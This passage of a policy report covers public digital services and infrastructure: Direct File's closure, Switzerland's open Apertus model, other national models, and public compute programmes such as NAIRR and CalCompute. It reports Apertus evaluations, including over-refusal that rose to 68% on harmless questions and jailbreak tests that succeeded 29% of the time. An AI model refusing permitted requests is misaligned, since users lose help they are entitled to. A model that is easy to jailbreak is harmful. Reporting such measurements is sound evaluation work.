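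Smith's worry about an agency that both prepares and audits tax returns is reasonable, because such an agency might have little reason to point out every deduction. Publishing the code and having outsiders test it would reduce that risk. Private companies have a conflict of interest too, since they earn more when customers don't find the free product.

### An industry with something to lose

The tax software industry had kept the government out of its market for most of two decades. Under the original Free File agreement, the IRS promised not to build its own filing software. It dropped that promise in December 2019, after the news organisation ProPublica revealed how companies were hiding their free products. The IRS still feared that companies would leave Free File if it competed with them. H&R Block left in 2020 anyway, and Intuit, the maker of market leader TurboTax, left in 2021. Zucker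 considers Intuit's departure critical because it removed much of the IRS's reason for caution.

Companies and their allies then campaigned against Direct File in Congress and the states. According to Zucker, the Free File companies warned states that their residents might lose access to free commercial products if the states took part. The attorneys general of 13 states also publicly opposed the service.

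A taxpayer who saves a $40 fee has little reason to lobby for a public service, but a tax-preparation company that could lose millions of such fees has a strong reason to lobby against it. This difference in incentives doesn't prove the allegation in the Economic Security Project's *New Treasury Report Shows Trump Administration Officially Kills Popular Direct File Tool* (2025) that the industry caused the closure. Republicans had their own objections to a larger role for the IRS, though the industry gave those objections well-funded support.

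Direct File's builders kept their plans quiet until May 2023 to avoid a fight. This worked, but it left little time to find allies. State tax departments heard the details only about seven months before the launch, and some later stayed out because they couldn't find the $500,000 to $2 million they needed to connect their systems.

### Money from a one-off law

Direct File never had a permanent appropriation. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 gave the IRS $15 million to study a free filing service, as part of about $80 billion for the agency. The IRS used the study money partly to develop a prototype, then paid for most of the pilot from the rest of the package. About 96% of the Direct File spending the IRS reported up to April 2024 came from that law.

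Congress had paid for a study but had never passed a law requiring the IRS to run the service, so the new administration could close it without an act of Congress. In July 2025 Congress provided another $15 million for a report on how to replace Direct File. Boddupalli and Crandall-Hollick argued in *Congress Could Improve Tax Filing* for making the service permanent by law. Such a law would have made closing the service slower and more visible, though the party that opposed Direct File controlled both houses in 2025 and could have changed the law.

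Free File has no law behind it either, only an agreement that the two sides renew periodically. It has lasted because rich, influential companies want it to. Direct File had satisfied users, but they were few and new. Its builders also had no plan for a Democratic loss in the 2024 election, which Zucker describes as "a contingency not worth planning for". Treasury and White House officials had asked only Democratic governors to join, which made the service look more partisan.

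### What survived

The IRS published most of Direct File's code in 2025, so other developers can reuse its tax rules and tests. *Direct File, fact graph, and a new way of building civic technology* (Thomas, Given and Zucker, 2026) proposes developing the fact graph further for a revived Direct File, state taxes and services other than tax. Volunteers also hope to extend the code. But tax law changes every year, and old code becomes unsafe to use unless someone pays experts to update and retest it.

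Some of the staff's knowledge also survives in *The Future of Tax Filing* (2026), a 15-chapter guide for anyone who tries to build such a service again. The Economic Security Project, a nonprofit that campaigned for Direct File, paid former team members to write it. No state or nonprofit has replaced the federal service. California's CalFile, which is older than Direct File, handles only state returns.

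The government also lost many of the people who could build such a service. On 1 March 2025 the General Services Administration closed 18F, its in-house software team, which had helped to build Direct File. Many other agencies had paid 18F for its work, but the administration could close the team however many customers it had. The US Digital Service, which lent about 29 people to the pilot, had become Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency in January.

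Closing 18F also left agencies with fewer colleagues to ask for help when they want to test an AI assistant or judge a contractor's work. Another administration could recruit a new team, but turning Direct File's prototype into a working service took about a year even with experienced people already in government.

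## Apertus and other national language models

GOV.UK Chat and New York's chatbot both depended on language models from private companies. In Switzerland, two federal universities, EPFL in Lausanne and ETH Zurich, built their own model, Apertus, with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). They released the first version in September 2025 and version 1.5 on 24 July 2026. Each version comes in two sizes, with 8 billion (8B) and 70 billion (70B) parameters, the learned numbers that determine how a model responds.

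Apertus is a model for others to build products on, so a town that wants an assistant for residents still has to build the application, connect it to official pages and test the result.

### What "fully open" lets a public body inspect

Apertus is a fully open model. EPFL's launch announcement, *Apertus*, promised access to the whole development process. Most downloadable models are only open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the parameters but keeps the training data private.

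| What the team publishes | What a public body could check |
|---|---|
| Training data and the scripts that prepared them | Whether the data include its own outdated pages |
| Training code and settings | Whether the team followed its stated method |
| Versions saved during training | When a fault first appeared |
| Final parameters | Exactly which version it is running |
| Evaluation code | Whether it gets the same scores |
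| A charter of principles | What the team wanted the model to do |

Apertus's developers used other AI models to judge its answers against the charter during training, according to a talk by Schlag, one of the project's leaders (*Democratizing the Foundation for Global Sovereign AI*, 2026).

The final parameters may be the most useful item for assurance. An office that runs its own copy can decide how long to keep using the version it tested, because no supplier can replace the model without the office's agreement.

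### How the team chose the training data

Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) describe in *Apertus* how they filtered text that web crawlers had collected between 2013 and 2024. Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers to stay away, and developers usually respect only the instructions in force when the crawler visited. The Apertus team instead looked up the instructions as of January 2025 for the largest sites, up to a million in English and a million in other languages. If a site had opted out of AI crawling by then, the team deleted all its pages, including those collected years earlier. This removed about 8% of the English text and 4% of the rest.

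Software then replaced email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers with markers. It searched only for these patterns, so names and home addresses could remain. In nine languages, another filter removed the 5% of documents it rated most toxic. This filter did not cover Romansh, the smallest of Switzerland's four national languages.

The final collection contained 15 trillion tokens, or word fragments, in 1,811 languages, and about 40% of it was not in English. To stop the model from memorising long passages, the team ignored about 2% of the tokens when updating the parameters. They tested this by planting passages from old books in the data up to 128 times, and found that the model did not reproduce them verbatim.

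### What it cost and how long the money lasts

The Swiss AI Initiative, which runs the project, began in December 2023 with more than 10 million GPU-hours (hours of work by a single AI chip) on Alps, the national supercomputer. The ETH Domain, the group of federal institutions that includes both universities, added CHF 20 million, according to EPFL's *Swiss AI Initiative*. Swisscom, the country's largest telecommunications company, contributes as a strategic partner, but the launch announcement gives no amount.

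The sums in the table are based on a computing price of $1.50 per GPU-hour, which is implied by a proposal, discussed below, for a multinational AI company. At $3 an hour, every sum would double.

| Use of computing | GPU-hours | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| Initial investment in the Swiss AI Initiative | 10 million | $15m |
| Training Apertus 1.0 70B, on 4,096 chips for three months | About 9 million | About $13m |
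| Whole Apertus 1.5 project | 9 million | $13.5m |
| Main training runs for Apertus 1.5 | About 2 million | About $3m |
| Grants to other research projects, per year | 10–20 million | $15m–$30m |

*Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that the main training runs for version 1.5 used less than a quarter of the project's allocation of computing time. The rest went on work such as experiments, fine-tuning and evaluation. A government that budgets only for the main runs could therefore run out of computing time long before it has a usable model. None of these sums includes salaries.

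Alps has about 11,000 chips, so 9 million GPU-hours is roughly 9% of what it can supply in a year. Other scientists need the machine too. For about two weeks, one of their projects took all of it during the day, so the Apertus team could train only at night and at weekends.

EPFL gives no end date for the CHF 20 million. The Swiss parliament sets a spending limit for the ETH Domain every four years, and the current one runs to the end of 2028. That gives the universities more certainty than an American agency has with a yearly appropriation, but they could still move money from Apertus to other research.

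The next version has already slipped. In May 2026 Schlag expected Apertus 2.0 later that year, but by September the official plan was 2027.

If funding stopped, users could keep their copies, because the licence allows anyone to use and change the model. But the model would fall further behind newer ones unless someone paid to retrain it.

### How good the model is

Version 1.5 is much better than version 1.0, but it still trails the leading open-weight models. The table gives the percentage scores that Xu and colleagues measured with extended reasoning switched off.

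| Test | Apertus 1.0 70B | Apertus 1.5 70B | Meta's Llama 3.3 70B | Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B | Google's Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) | 70.1 | 76.5 | 87.6 | 89.5 | 90.5 |
| Similar questions in many languages (Global-MMLU) | 62.9 | 66.5 | 77.7 | 83.0 | 84.7 |
| Knowledge of Switzerland (SwitzerlandQA) | 67.3 | 69.8 | 74.2 | 74.3 | 77.8 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 65.1 | 87.8 | 90.2 | 88.0 | 90.9 |
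| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 34.4 | 64.0 | 75.0 | 89.6 | 96.4 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 46.6 | 70.3 | 85.0 | 96.2 | 92.0 |

Llama 3.3, from December 2024, outscores the July 2026 version of Apertus on all six tests. Gemma 4 has less than half as many parameters as the larger Apertus model but scores higher on the Apertus team's own test of knowledge about Switzerland.

Openness explains only part of the gap. K2-V2, a fully open 70B model from a university in Abu Dhabi, scored 88.1% on the exam questions and 71.2% on the Swiss ones. Its developers may have been less strict about excluding websites that opted out, which would have given them more text to train on.

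Apertus is behind commercial models. An engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss company that builds products on Apertus, estimated that version 1.0 was about two years behind the best American models when it came out.

Romansh is the clearest success. Bilingual reviewers scored translations from German into Sursilvan, a variety of Romansh, without knowing which model had produced each one. Apertus 1.5 8B averaged 77 out of 100, up from 52 for version 1.0. Ministral 3 8B, from the French company Mistral, scored zero. The reviewers were members of the Apertus team and their professional contacts, so the test wasn't independent, but the difference is very large. Romansh speakers make up well under 1% of the Swiss population, too few to give a company much reason to serve them.

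Factual accuracy is a serious weakness of Apertus. On short factual questions, Apertus 1.5 70B answered 23% correctly, gave false answers to 60% and declined to answer the rest. Version 1.0 did slightly better, with 27% correct and 54% false. An AI model marked these answers, but using a second marker changed the rates by no more than two percentage points. A public body would therefore have to connect Apertus to official pages, as GDS does with Claude.

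It would also need to add its own safeguards. In a test that combined plainly harmful requests with jailbreaks, 29% of attempts succeeded against Apertus 1.5 70B, compared with 1.6% for Alibaba's much smaller Qwen3.5 9B. Apertus can also be too cautious. On a set of mostly harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, the 70B model's refusal rate rose from 3% to 68% during the later stages of training.

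An update can also make a model worse at a task it used to handle. Between versions 1.0 and 1.5, the 8B model's score for translating English into Serbian in the Cyrillic alphabet fell from 54.9 to 8.2. The score is based on matching characters, so the model may have switched to the Latin alphabet, but a resident reading the translation would still notice the change. An office should run its own tests before installing a new version, even one with better average scores.

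### Ticino's translation service

The best-documented public use of Apertus is in Ticino, an Italian-speaking canton whose officials handle documents in German, French, Romanian, Ukrainian and other languages. Staff could use online translators such as DeepL, but had to remove any confidential details by hand first. The canton now runs a translation tool in its own data centre, so the documents stay there.

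Artificialy built the tool by fine-tuning Apertus 8B on translation examples, the last of them prepared by human translators. EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino* reports the company's own benchmark results.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Apertus 8B before fine-tuning | 90% |
| Meta's Llama Scout | 91.4% |
| Apertus 70B | 92% |
| Apertus 8B after fine-tuning | 94% |

Before fine-tuning, Apertus, the model Ticino chose, scored lower than Meta's Llama. Fine-tuning raised its score by four points, but the supplier reported no score for a fine-tuned Llama, which might have improved as much. The results therefore support the view that Apertus was good enough, but they don't show that it was the best model available. The supplier also ran the benchmark itself, so the results don't count as assurance.

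About 100 employees were due to test the tool and report problems. Their reports should reveal awkward or obviously wrong translations, but an employee who can't read the original may not notice when a fluent sentence has the wrong meaning. The canton could reduce this risk by paying translators to check a random sample, plus extra documents from the migration office, where a mistake could affect someone's right to stay.

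Ticino's previous tool, also from Artificialy, used a Mistral model. The canton kept its supplier and changed the model, much as GDS did when it moved from OpenAI to Anthropic. Being able to switch models this way makes Apertus easy to adopt and just as easy to replace if a better one appears.

### Verdicts after a year

Ibrahim (2026) reports in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* that people had downloaded Apertus more than four million times by September 2026. Downloads are a poor measure of use, since one developer may download a model many times and never release anything. The project's community lead, Oleg Lavrovsky, knew of at least 70 outside deployments and more than 100 adapted versions.

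Journalists at Bajour, a news site in Basel, search years of cantonal parliament transcripts with an Apertus tool and compare what politicians said with what they later did, according to CSCS (2026). The global partnership Current AI has also built a prototype chatbot on the model (EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot*).

Liip, a Zurich digital agency, tested Apertus in ZüriCityGPT, its tool for answering residents' questions about the city. Version 1.5 gave more useful answers than its predecessor and more often indicated when it lacked information. But it did worse than commercial models on the criterion Liip considers most important, whether the sources support every part of an answer. Liip had not used Apertus for any client.

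One mistake in Liip's tests was a wrong figure for Zurich's population. The search software had failed to pick the most recent source, so a better model might have made the same mistake.

The harshest critics of Apertus objected to its cost. The journalist François Pilet mocked an early answer that described Chillon Castle, on the shore of Lake Geneva, as a village in the middle of the lake. SwissCommunity's *Apertus Switzerland offers the world a Romansh speaking AI model* reports his complaint that the universities had spent CHF 10 million on "a modern art performance". His figure is plausible because it is close to the illustrative value of the computing for version 1.0.

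His complaint is fair if the aim was to give the public a good chatbot, because free commercial ones were much better. But the universities also wanted to train engineers and give researchers a model they could study. Those benefits are real, though harder to measure than a chatbot's factual errors.

### Who pays to run it

After a model is published, someone still has to pay for the chips to run it. Ticino bought its own chips, Swisscom offers Apertus to business customers, and CSCS runs a service for Swiss academics.

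For everyone else, the main free service is the Public AI Inference Utility, a website that an American nonprofit developed. Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026) calls it the official international deployer of Apertus. Visitors can use the smaller model without an account. The announcement doesn't say who pays for the computing. A public office that relied on the free service would need to know this, because its assistant could stop working if a donor stopped paying.

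Such an office could move to another provider. Xu and colleagues timed the larger model on six services, including their own, and average response times ranged from 1.9 to 4.3 seconds. The model should give much the same answers on any service that uses the same parameters and settings, so changing provider requires less retesting than changing model.

### Does openness amount to assurance?

Anyone can check Apertus because it is open, but openness doesn't fund the checking. A senior official in the canton of Ticino, one of the Apertus team's best-known customers, misdescribed the training data even though the team had published its method in detail. Rudi Belotti, who oversees the canton's computer systems, said the data were free of copyright and that their owners had released them for AI training. In fact, most web pages are under copyright, and the team used public pages unless the site's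 owner had opted out. Where the team couldn't retrieve a robots.txt file, it assumed that it had permission.

Claims about legal compliance differ in a similar way. Schlag gives Apertus a tick for complying with Article 53 of the EU's AI Act, which covers documentation and copyright policy for general-purpose models, but the technical report for version 1.5 does not claim that the team's documents are legally sufficient.

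Outsiders have checked parts of the project. The European Open Source AI Index records which components of a model are public and lists the Apertus training data as released. Before releasing version 1.5, the team gave outside organisations early access to look for dangerous uses, such as help with making weapons. The team keeps the test criteria secret so that criminals can't use them, and provides its own review on request. A canton could not learn from either check how often Apertus gives claimants wrong advice about benefits.

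Repeating the training to confirm the team's account would cost about $13 million in computing, which few organisations could afford. Testing the finished product is far cheaper, at about $10,000 to mark 3,000 answers. A funder that set aside 1% of the value of the computing for version 1.5 would have $135,000, enough for 13 such tests of products built on Apertus.

Openness would make those tests more useful. A tester who found a repeated mistake could look for its source in the training data, and every other user of the same version could benefit from the result.

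### Four other public models

*The Global Rise of Public AI* (Sitaraman and Parek, 2025) compares how nine governments are building public AI and finds that they divide the work with companies in very different ways. Language model projects vary similarly. The sums below were announced when each project began.

| Model | Main public funder | Announced money and term | Approach |
|---|---|---|---|
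| SEA-LION (Singapore) | National Research Foundation | S$70m over two years from December 2023, for a wider programme | Mostly adapts existing models to Southeast Asian languages |
| GPT-NL (Netherlands) | Ministry of Economic Affairs | €13.5m, announced in November 2023 | Trains a new model on data it has permission to use |
| OpenEuroLLM (EU) | Digital Europe Programme | €37.4m over three years from February 2025, including €20.6m from the EU | Trains new models for all official EU languages |
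| TAIDE (Taiwan) | National Science and Technology Council | About US$7.4m, from 2023 | First versions adapted Meta's Llama for Taiwan |

Adapting a model is much cheaper than training one, because another developer has already paid for most of the computing. But a public body can't inspect the training data if the original developer kept it private. Singapore avoided this problem in one version of SEA-LION by building it on Apertus. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, the national programme that develops SEA-LION, told Ibrahim that the team wanted to know exactly what data had gone into the model.

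The projects serve different languages, so a single ranking of their quality would mean little. For example, in the blind test of translations, the 22B model from EuroLLM, a separate EU-backed project, scored 85 for English into Dutch, compared with 74 for Apertus 1.5 8B. The same EuroLLM model scored only 3.5 for German into Sursilvan. SEA-LION is also checked mainly by its builder, AI Singapore, which runs the leaderboard that supplies its main scores.

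Public-sector use appears limited. SEA-LION's best-known adopter is a private company, the Indonesian technology group GoTo. A Taiwanese university has used TAIDE to answer questions about farming. The Netherlands Forensic Institute, a government laboratory, is one of GPT-NL's developers, so it is a likely public user.

### An "Airbus for AI"

Several countries could share the cost of one model instead of each paying for its own. *Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) proposes a company modelled on Airbus, which France, Germany, Britain and Spain built up together because none of their national firms could compete with Boeing alone. The company would train large models, which each member country would adapt to its own languages and run in its own data centres.

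They argue that a country that spends $30 million on a public model, or even $500 million on a data centre, can't seriously compete with the leading American and Chinese companies. They put the price of a leading model at $2 billion, which would be $500 million each if four countries shared it, or $100 million each for twenty. One rich country can already afford a model on the scale of Apertus, so the case for sharing depends on whether countries need something much better.

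The company would start with a team of ten working for three months with existing open models and 100,000 GPU-hours, worth about $150,000, to produce a first product and test demand. Salaries would probably cost more than the computing, adding $375,000 at $150,000 per person a year.

Joshua Tan also leads the Public AI Inference Utility, which would benefit from more public models. But he and his co-authors take the objections seriously and list several themselves:

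- Governments may favour their own companies over the best supplier, as happened with Gaia-X, a European cloud project.
- Subsidies can keep a weak company alive, so the plan needs milestones and a way to shut the company down.
- Members may change their minds about paying. Disputes over money delayed both the ITER fusion reactor and the Galileo satellite system.

The comparison with aircraft also has limits. Airbus sold expensive aircraft to a small number of airlines, many of them under government influence, so its founders could help secure orders. AI has millions of customers, who can change supplier in minutes or download a good model for free. Governments could still promise to buy the company's services for their own offices if the model passed an accuracy test.

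Sharing costs could also mean that small languages are neglected. A company trying to compete with OpenAI would have little reason to spend time on Romansh. The proposal leaves language work to the member countries, so Switzerland would still have to pay for some of what Apertus does best.

As an optional part of the plan, a country that ran its national company as a regulated utility could fund independent audits through a small charge on the company's revenue. Tan and colleagues suggest no rate, but a 1% charge on $100 million in annual revenue would raise $1 million a year, enough to mark 3,000 answers from each of 100 public services. The audits they describe cover robustness, bias and misuse, so a regulator would have to add a test of whether the answers are correct.

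## Public computing power: the US National AI Research Resource and its counterparts

Swiss universities could train Apertus because Switzerland already had a national supercomputer. Most researchers have nothing like it, so some governments provide public compute, which is computing power for AI that a government pays for and allocates by rules rather than price. In the United States, the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's university research, provides it through the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). NAIRR fits this definition only loosely because companies donate much of its computing power.

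### Who applies and what they get

Through NAIRR, which has no supercomputer of its own, NSF coordinates machines, cloud credits, data and models that belong to other organisations. Researchers and teachers apply for them through a shared website. NSF awards computing time monthly, separately from its grant competitions, according to *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026), an article from Granted, a company that helps people find grants. A team can therefore get computing time without waiting for a grant deadline, but it has to find the money for salaries elsewhere.

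The awards vary in size. David Baker, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry, received 5,000 hours on a supercomputer in Texas, according to NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators*. An award from the chip company Nvidia provides at least four of its DGX servers for at least a month, plus technical help, according to AInauten's *NAIRR Science Program Reshapes Scientific Research, Powered by NVIDIA AI Infrastructure*. With eight chips in each server, that minimum comes to about 23,000 GPU-hours, worth roughly $35,000 at the $1.50 an hour used earlier for Apertus. That would be plenty for adapting a small model to a new task, but the main training runs for Apertus 1.5 used about 87 times as many GPU-hours.

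NSF's overview of the resource gives a value for some of the donations that companies and foundations promised during the pilot.

| Donor | Main contribution | Stated value |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Cloud computing, software and training | $30m |
| Microsoft | Cloud credits and access to models | $20m |
| Datavant | Tools for linking health records privately | $2.6m |
| Vocareum | Online AI coursework for 20,000 students | $2.4m |
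| OpenAI | Access to models, mostly for research on safety, evaluation and social effects | Up to $1.25m |
| Omidyar Network | Computing, staff time and expertise | $0.5m |
| Another partner | Cloud credits for work with sensitive data | Up to $0.5m |

These come to about $57 million. The cost to the donors may be much lower, because a cloud company can give away capacity it would not have sold. Some gifts, such as the one million GPU-hours that NSF announced from the cloud company Voltage Park, have no stated value. At $1.50 to $3 an hour, those hours would be worth $1.5 million to $3 million.

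The government pays for the supercomputers that NSF supports at universities, and the Energy Department offered time on one of its own. Other agencies supply data and advice. NSF has not published a total for these public contributions, so nobody can calculate exactly how much of the resource depends on donations. But two companies account for nearly nine-tenths of the donations with a stated value, and either could leave when its commitment ends.

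### From the pilot to an operations centre

Congress ordered a study of a national AI research resource in 2020. The study's task force included Oren Etzioni, who later founded TrueMedia. In its final report, in January 2023, the task force estimated that a full resource would cost $2.6 billion over six years, including $55 million to $65 million a year for the organisation that would run it.

NSF opened a far smaller pilot in January 2024 under an executive order from President Biden. The first round had 35 projects, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSF, DOE Announce Selection of 35 National AI Research Resource Pilot Projects*. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but his administration's AI Action Plan supported the resource that July. In September 2025 NSF published *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, which invited bids to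 run a permanent operations centre.

The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure*. NSF kept it going, and on 1 September 2026 it announced that the San Diego Supercomputer Center would run the operations centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The two centres will build a single website for applications, coordinate the organisations that supply computing, and train and support users.

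| Date | Reported use since the launch |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | Over 400 research teams |
| After two years | Over 600 research teams and 6,000 students |
| After two years, according to Nvidia | Over 700 projects |
| September 2026, according to NSF | Over 800 projects |
| September 2026, according to San Diego | About 900 research teams and educators |

The counts differ partly because some include teachers and others don't. They also measure activity rather than quality, so a project counts even if it produces no results.

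### What the money comes to

The centre's budget is $35 million over five years, according to San Diego's own announcement, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem with the Launch of the NSF NAIRR Operations* (Bruch, 2026). The average of $7 million a year is about an eighth of what the task force thought the operator would need. In 2025, FedScoop's *NSF announces up to $35 million to stand up AI research resource* correctly gave $35 million as the maximum for the whole award, but Tech Brew's *A government resource for AI research will get a new operation center* reported $35 million a year for up to five years, which would be $175 million.

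A reported addition of $400 million for the resource in 2026 is much harder to believe. The NSF office responsible for advanced computing invested a total of about $245 million in the 2024 fiscal year, according to slides its director presented for NSF. NSF spends a total of about $700 million a year on training AI researchers and building AI research infrastructure, according to *NSF Brief February 2026* (2026) from AAU, an association of leading research universities. An extra $400 million for NAIRR would have greatly increased either budget, in a year when Congress cut NSF's total funding by $310 million. NSF's budget request for 2026 proposed only to continue the pilot, as a "proof of concept" for a possible full resource.

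No official figure for 2026 supports the claim either. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing for a July hearing, notes that NSF's latest budget request gives no estimate of the agency's 2026 AI spending. The $400 million may be a mislabeled figure for a wider AI budget, and it should not be counted as NAIRR funding.

Dividing each sum by 700 projects shows how much the choice of figure matters.

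| Sum | Per project |
|---|---|
| Operations centre, one year ($7m) | $10,000 |
| Operations centre, five years ($35m) | $50,000 |
| Donations with a stated value ($57m) | $82,000 |
| Unsupported addition for 2026 ($400m) | $571,000 |

None of these is the size of a typical award. The centre's money pays for running the resource, and future projects will share it. The computing comes from donors and other public budgets. For example, the administration requested $81.5 million for 2027 to continue building a large computing facility in Texas that NAIRR users will need. That request is over 11 times the centre's average annual budget.

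### The bill in Congress

NSF runs the resource under its general powers, and no law requires it to continue. Members of Congress have been trying to pass one since 2023. The current version, the CREATE AI Act (H.R. 2385), dates from March 2025. The House Science Committee approved it by 29 votes to none on 25 June 2026, and it had gone no further by 2 September, according to LegiScan's *US HB2385* (2025). The bill will lapse unless the full House and the Senate pass it and the president signs it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

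The House Science Committee considered an *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 2385* (2026) that would make several useful changes. It would define who is eligible and authorise other federal agencies to contribute computing or money. NSF could charge fees and keep them if it also offered a free tier. The operator would have to publish a yearly review of the resource's performance. This would be more informative than a count of projects, but the operator would be judging its own work.

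The bill would give the resource limited protection. NSF would have to establish NAIRR only if its director decided that the pilot had succeeded. The bill also authorises no specific sum. It would give the programme a legal basis, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

A 2022 law authorised $18.9 billion for NSF in 2027. The administration asked for about $4 billion, and a House subcommittee proposed $7 billion, 20% less than in 2026, according to FABBS's *House Subcommittee Advances FY27 Budget for NSF* (2026). The House figure is 37% of the authorised amount.

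These cuts could affect NAIRR even if the centre keeps its five-year award. NSF expects that, under the administration's budget, it would fund 7% of competitive proposals instead of 18%. Researchers with free computing but no grant may be unable to hire anyone to use it. The centre could also lose its award. Government Executive reported that NSF began ending selected grants in April 2025, including some for work on detecting deepfakes.

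NAIRR has political advantages that Direct File lacked. Its bill has sponsors from both parties, and it doesn't threaten any powerful company's sales. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, endorses the bill, according to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act* (2026). Companies that donate computing also introduce thousands of students to their products.

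The greater danger may be that Congress ties NAIRR to the more divisive question of overriding state AI laws. The bill's lead sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, is also working with a Democrat on a draft AI law that would give NAIRR a legal basis and override many state AI laws, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Opponents of overriding state laws could delay NAIRR's legal basis too.

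### CalCompute: a legal basis without money

Unlike Congress, California has passed a law to provide public computing power. Senate Bill 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, provides for a public computing cluster called CalCompute. The law is better known for its safety rules for the largest AI developers. In 2024, Newsom vetoed an earlier bill that combined CalCompute with stricter rules.

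The law creates a 14-member group of academics, labour representatives and technology experts to design the cluster, which would preferably be within the University of California, but it doesn't order anyone to build it. The group's plan is due by 1 January 2027 and has to cover the cost, possible sources of funding and how to choose users.

Senate Bill 53 included no money for CalCompute, not even for planning. Its CalCompute section takes effect only when the legislature appropriates money for it. A legislature short of money can therefore prevent the project from starting without repealing anything.

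One clear strength of CalCompute's design is that the law requires it to include expert staff to run the computing platform and help others use it. A small nonprofit that has never trained a model might need that help more than the chips. The law doesn't require experts in elections or benefits, who would have to check the results.

### Britain: cancelled, then restored

Britain's supercomputers depend on ministers' spending decisions, which can change quickly. The Conservative government promised £800 million for a very powerful machine at the University of Edinburgh and £500 million to expand the AI Research Resource, a group of supercomputers for AI researchers. In August 2024, a month after winning the election, the Labour government cancelled both. It said its predecessor had announced the £1.3 billion without setting the money aside. Edinburgh had already spent about £31 million on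 a building for its machine.

In June 2025, Labour reversed its earlier cancellation and promised up to £750 million for the Edinburgh supercomputer and about £1 billion to expand the AI Research Resource's capacity twentyfold by 2030. The total was more than it had cancelled, but researchers had lost about ten months and had good reason to doubt future promises.

When the government changed, Isambard-AI, a £225 million machine in Bristol, already had a signed contract and was half built. This protected it from being cancelled like Edinburgh's machine, which had only been announced. Isambard-AI opened fully in July 2025.

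Smaller machines have also grown. EPCC (2026), Edinburgh's supercomputing centre, reported in spring 2026 that its Cirrus system was doubling in size and had become a national resource. Britain's large one-off spending on machines doesn't settle who will pay for their electricity and staff, or for replacing their chips after several years.

### How much of this reaches civic AI?

NSF's overview of NAIRR doesn't give the number of projects on elections or public services. In 2025, NSF highlighted agriculture, drug discovery, cybersecurity and education. One project with a clear use for civic AI is at the University of Utah, where doctoral students are testing the accuracy and reliability of compressed language models, cut-down versions that cost less to run. A county that wanted a cheap assistant would benefit from knowing how much accuracy it would lose, but it would still have to test its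 own assistant on its state's rules.

Federal agencies offer NAIRR users some help with evaluation. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) advises on testing, and the Food and Drug Administration shares test methods and data for medical AI. Researchers who want to test voter assistants need something similar, such as a verified set of questions on ballot deadlines, but no agency on NSF's list supplies one.

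Local election offices may not qualify for computing under the House bill. It covers researchers, teachers and students at universities, nonprofits, federal agencies and some small businesses. Federal employees can also apply if their agency's work requires it, so a team like the one behind Direct File would probably qualify. The bill doesn't name state or local offices, although NSF and the White House science office could add them. Unless they do, a county would need a university or nonprofit as a partner.

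Computing is also a small part of the cost of a voter assistant. The estimates below assume that computing costs five cents per answer, that experts earn $40 an hour, and that the office runs a 3,000-question test six times a year.

| Annual need | Illustrative cost | Would a computing award cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Generating 18,000 test answers | $900 | Yes, as part of a research project |
| Marking the answers | $60,000 | No |
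| One person to keep the rules up to date | $80,000 | No |
| Answering a million voters' questions | $50,000 | Probably not, since the awards are for research |

A computing award would cover less than 1% of this budget. Even if NAIRR paid for the voters' questions too, nearly three-quarters of the cost would remain.

Some civic projects could make better use of the computing. A university could fine-tune an open model to translate voting information, as Ticino's supplier did for official documents, or train an AI marker and measure how many mistakes it misses. AI that writes mathematical proofs about conventional software also needs a lot of computing. A temporary award suits these one-off research tasks much better than it suits a service that has to be right every day.

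Donated computing can also compromise the independence of a test. Brandi Geurkink, who heads the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, told Tech Brew that researchers need safeguards against government as well as corporate influence. A team that tested ChatGPT with OpenAI's credits, or a federal chatbot on NAIRR, would depend on the institution it was judging. The risk is easy to avoid for a voter assistant, since a foundation could buy the $900 of computing.

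### Paying for people who test

Two other federal programmes come closer to paying for the missing staff. NSF's programme for regional AI hubs offers about $100 million for around ten awards, and the money is for people instead of chips, according to Granted's *NSF 26-513 Opens a Second AI Hub Competition* (2026). NSF says a hub will bring together universities, government, industry and charities, so a state election office could in principle take part. But the hubs are meant to widen access to computing and train people to use it, so an applicant would have to show that testing a voter assistant served that purpose. NSF plans to accept proposals every November.

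The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a part of NIST, already employs people to test AI models. Congress gave it up to $10 million for 2026, and the administration requested $27 million for 2027. A bill that the House Science Committee approved on the same day as the NAIRR bill would authorise $20 million a year. Obernolte called that "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure, Roll Call reported.

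The center's planned work for 2027 focuses on the capabilities of advanced models, their security flaws and threats to national security. An election office could learn from this work that a model is hard to hijack, but still not know whether it gives the right deadline for a postal ballot.

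## OpenSSL and Let's Encrypt: how nonprofit internet infrastructure found lasting money

OpenSSL and Let's Encrypt, two free internet security projects, have found the lasting income that temporary computing awards can't provide. OpenSSL is a software library that other programs use to encrypt what they send. The project had very little money until a serious security flaw came to light in 2014, and it now sells support to companies. Let's Encrypt has issued free certificates since 2015. These are small files that let a browser confirm it has reached the real website. Sponsors and donors cover the cost.

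### OpenSSL before Heartbleed

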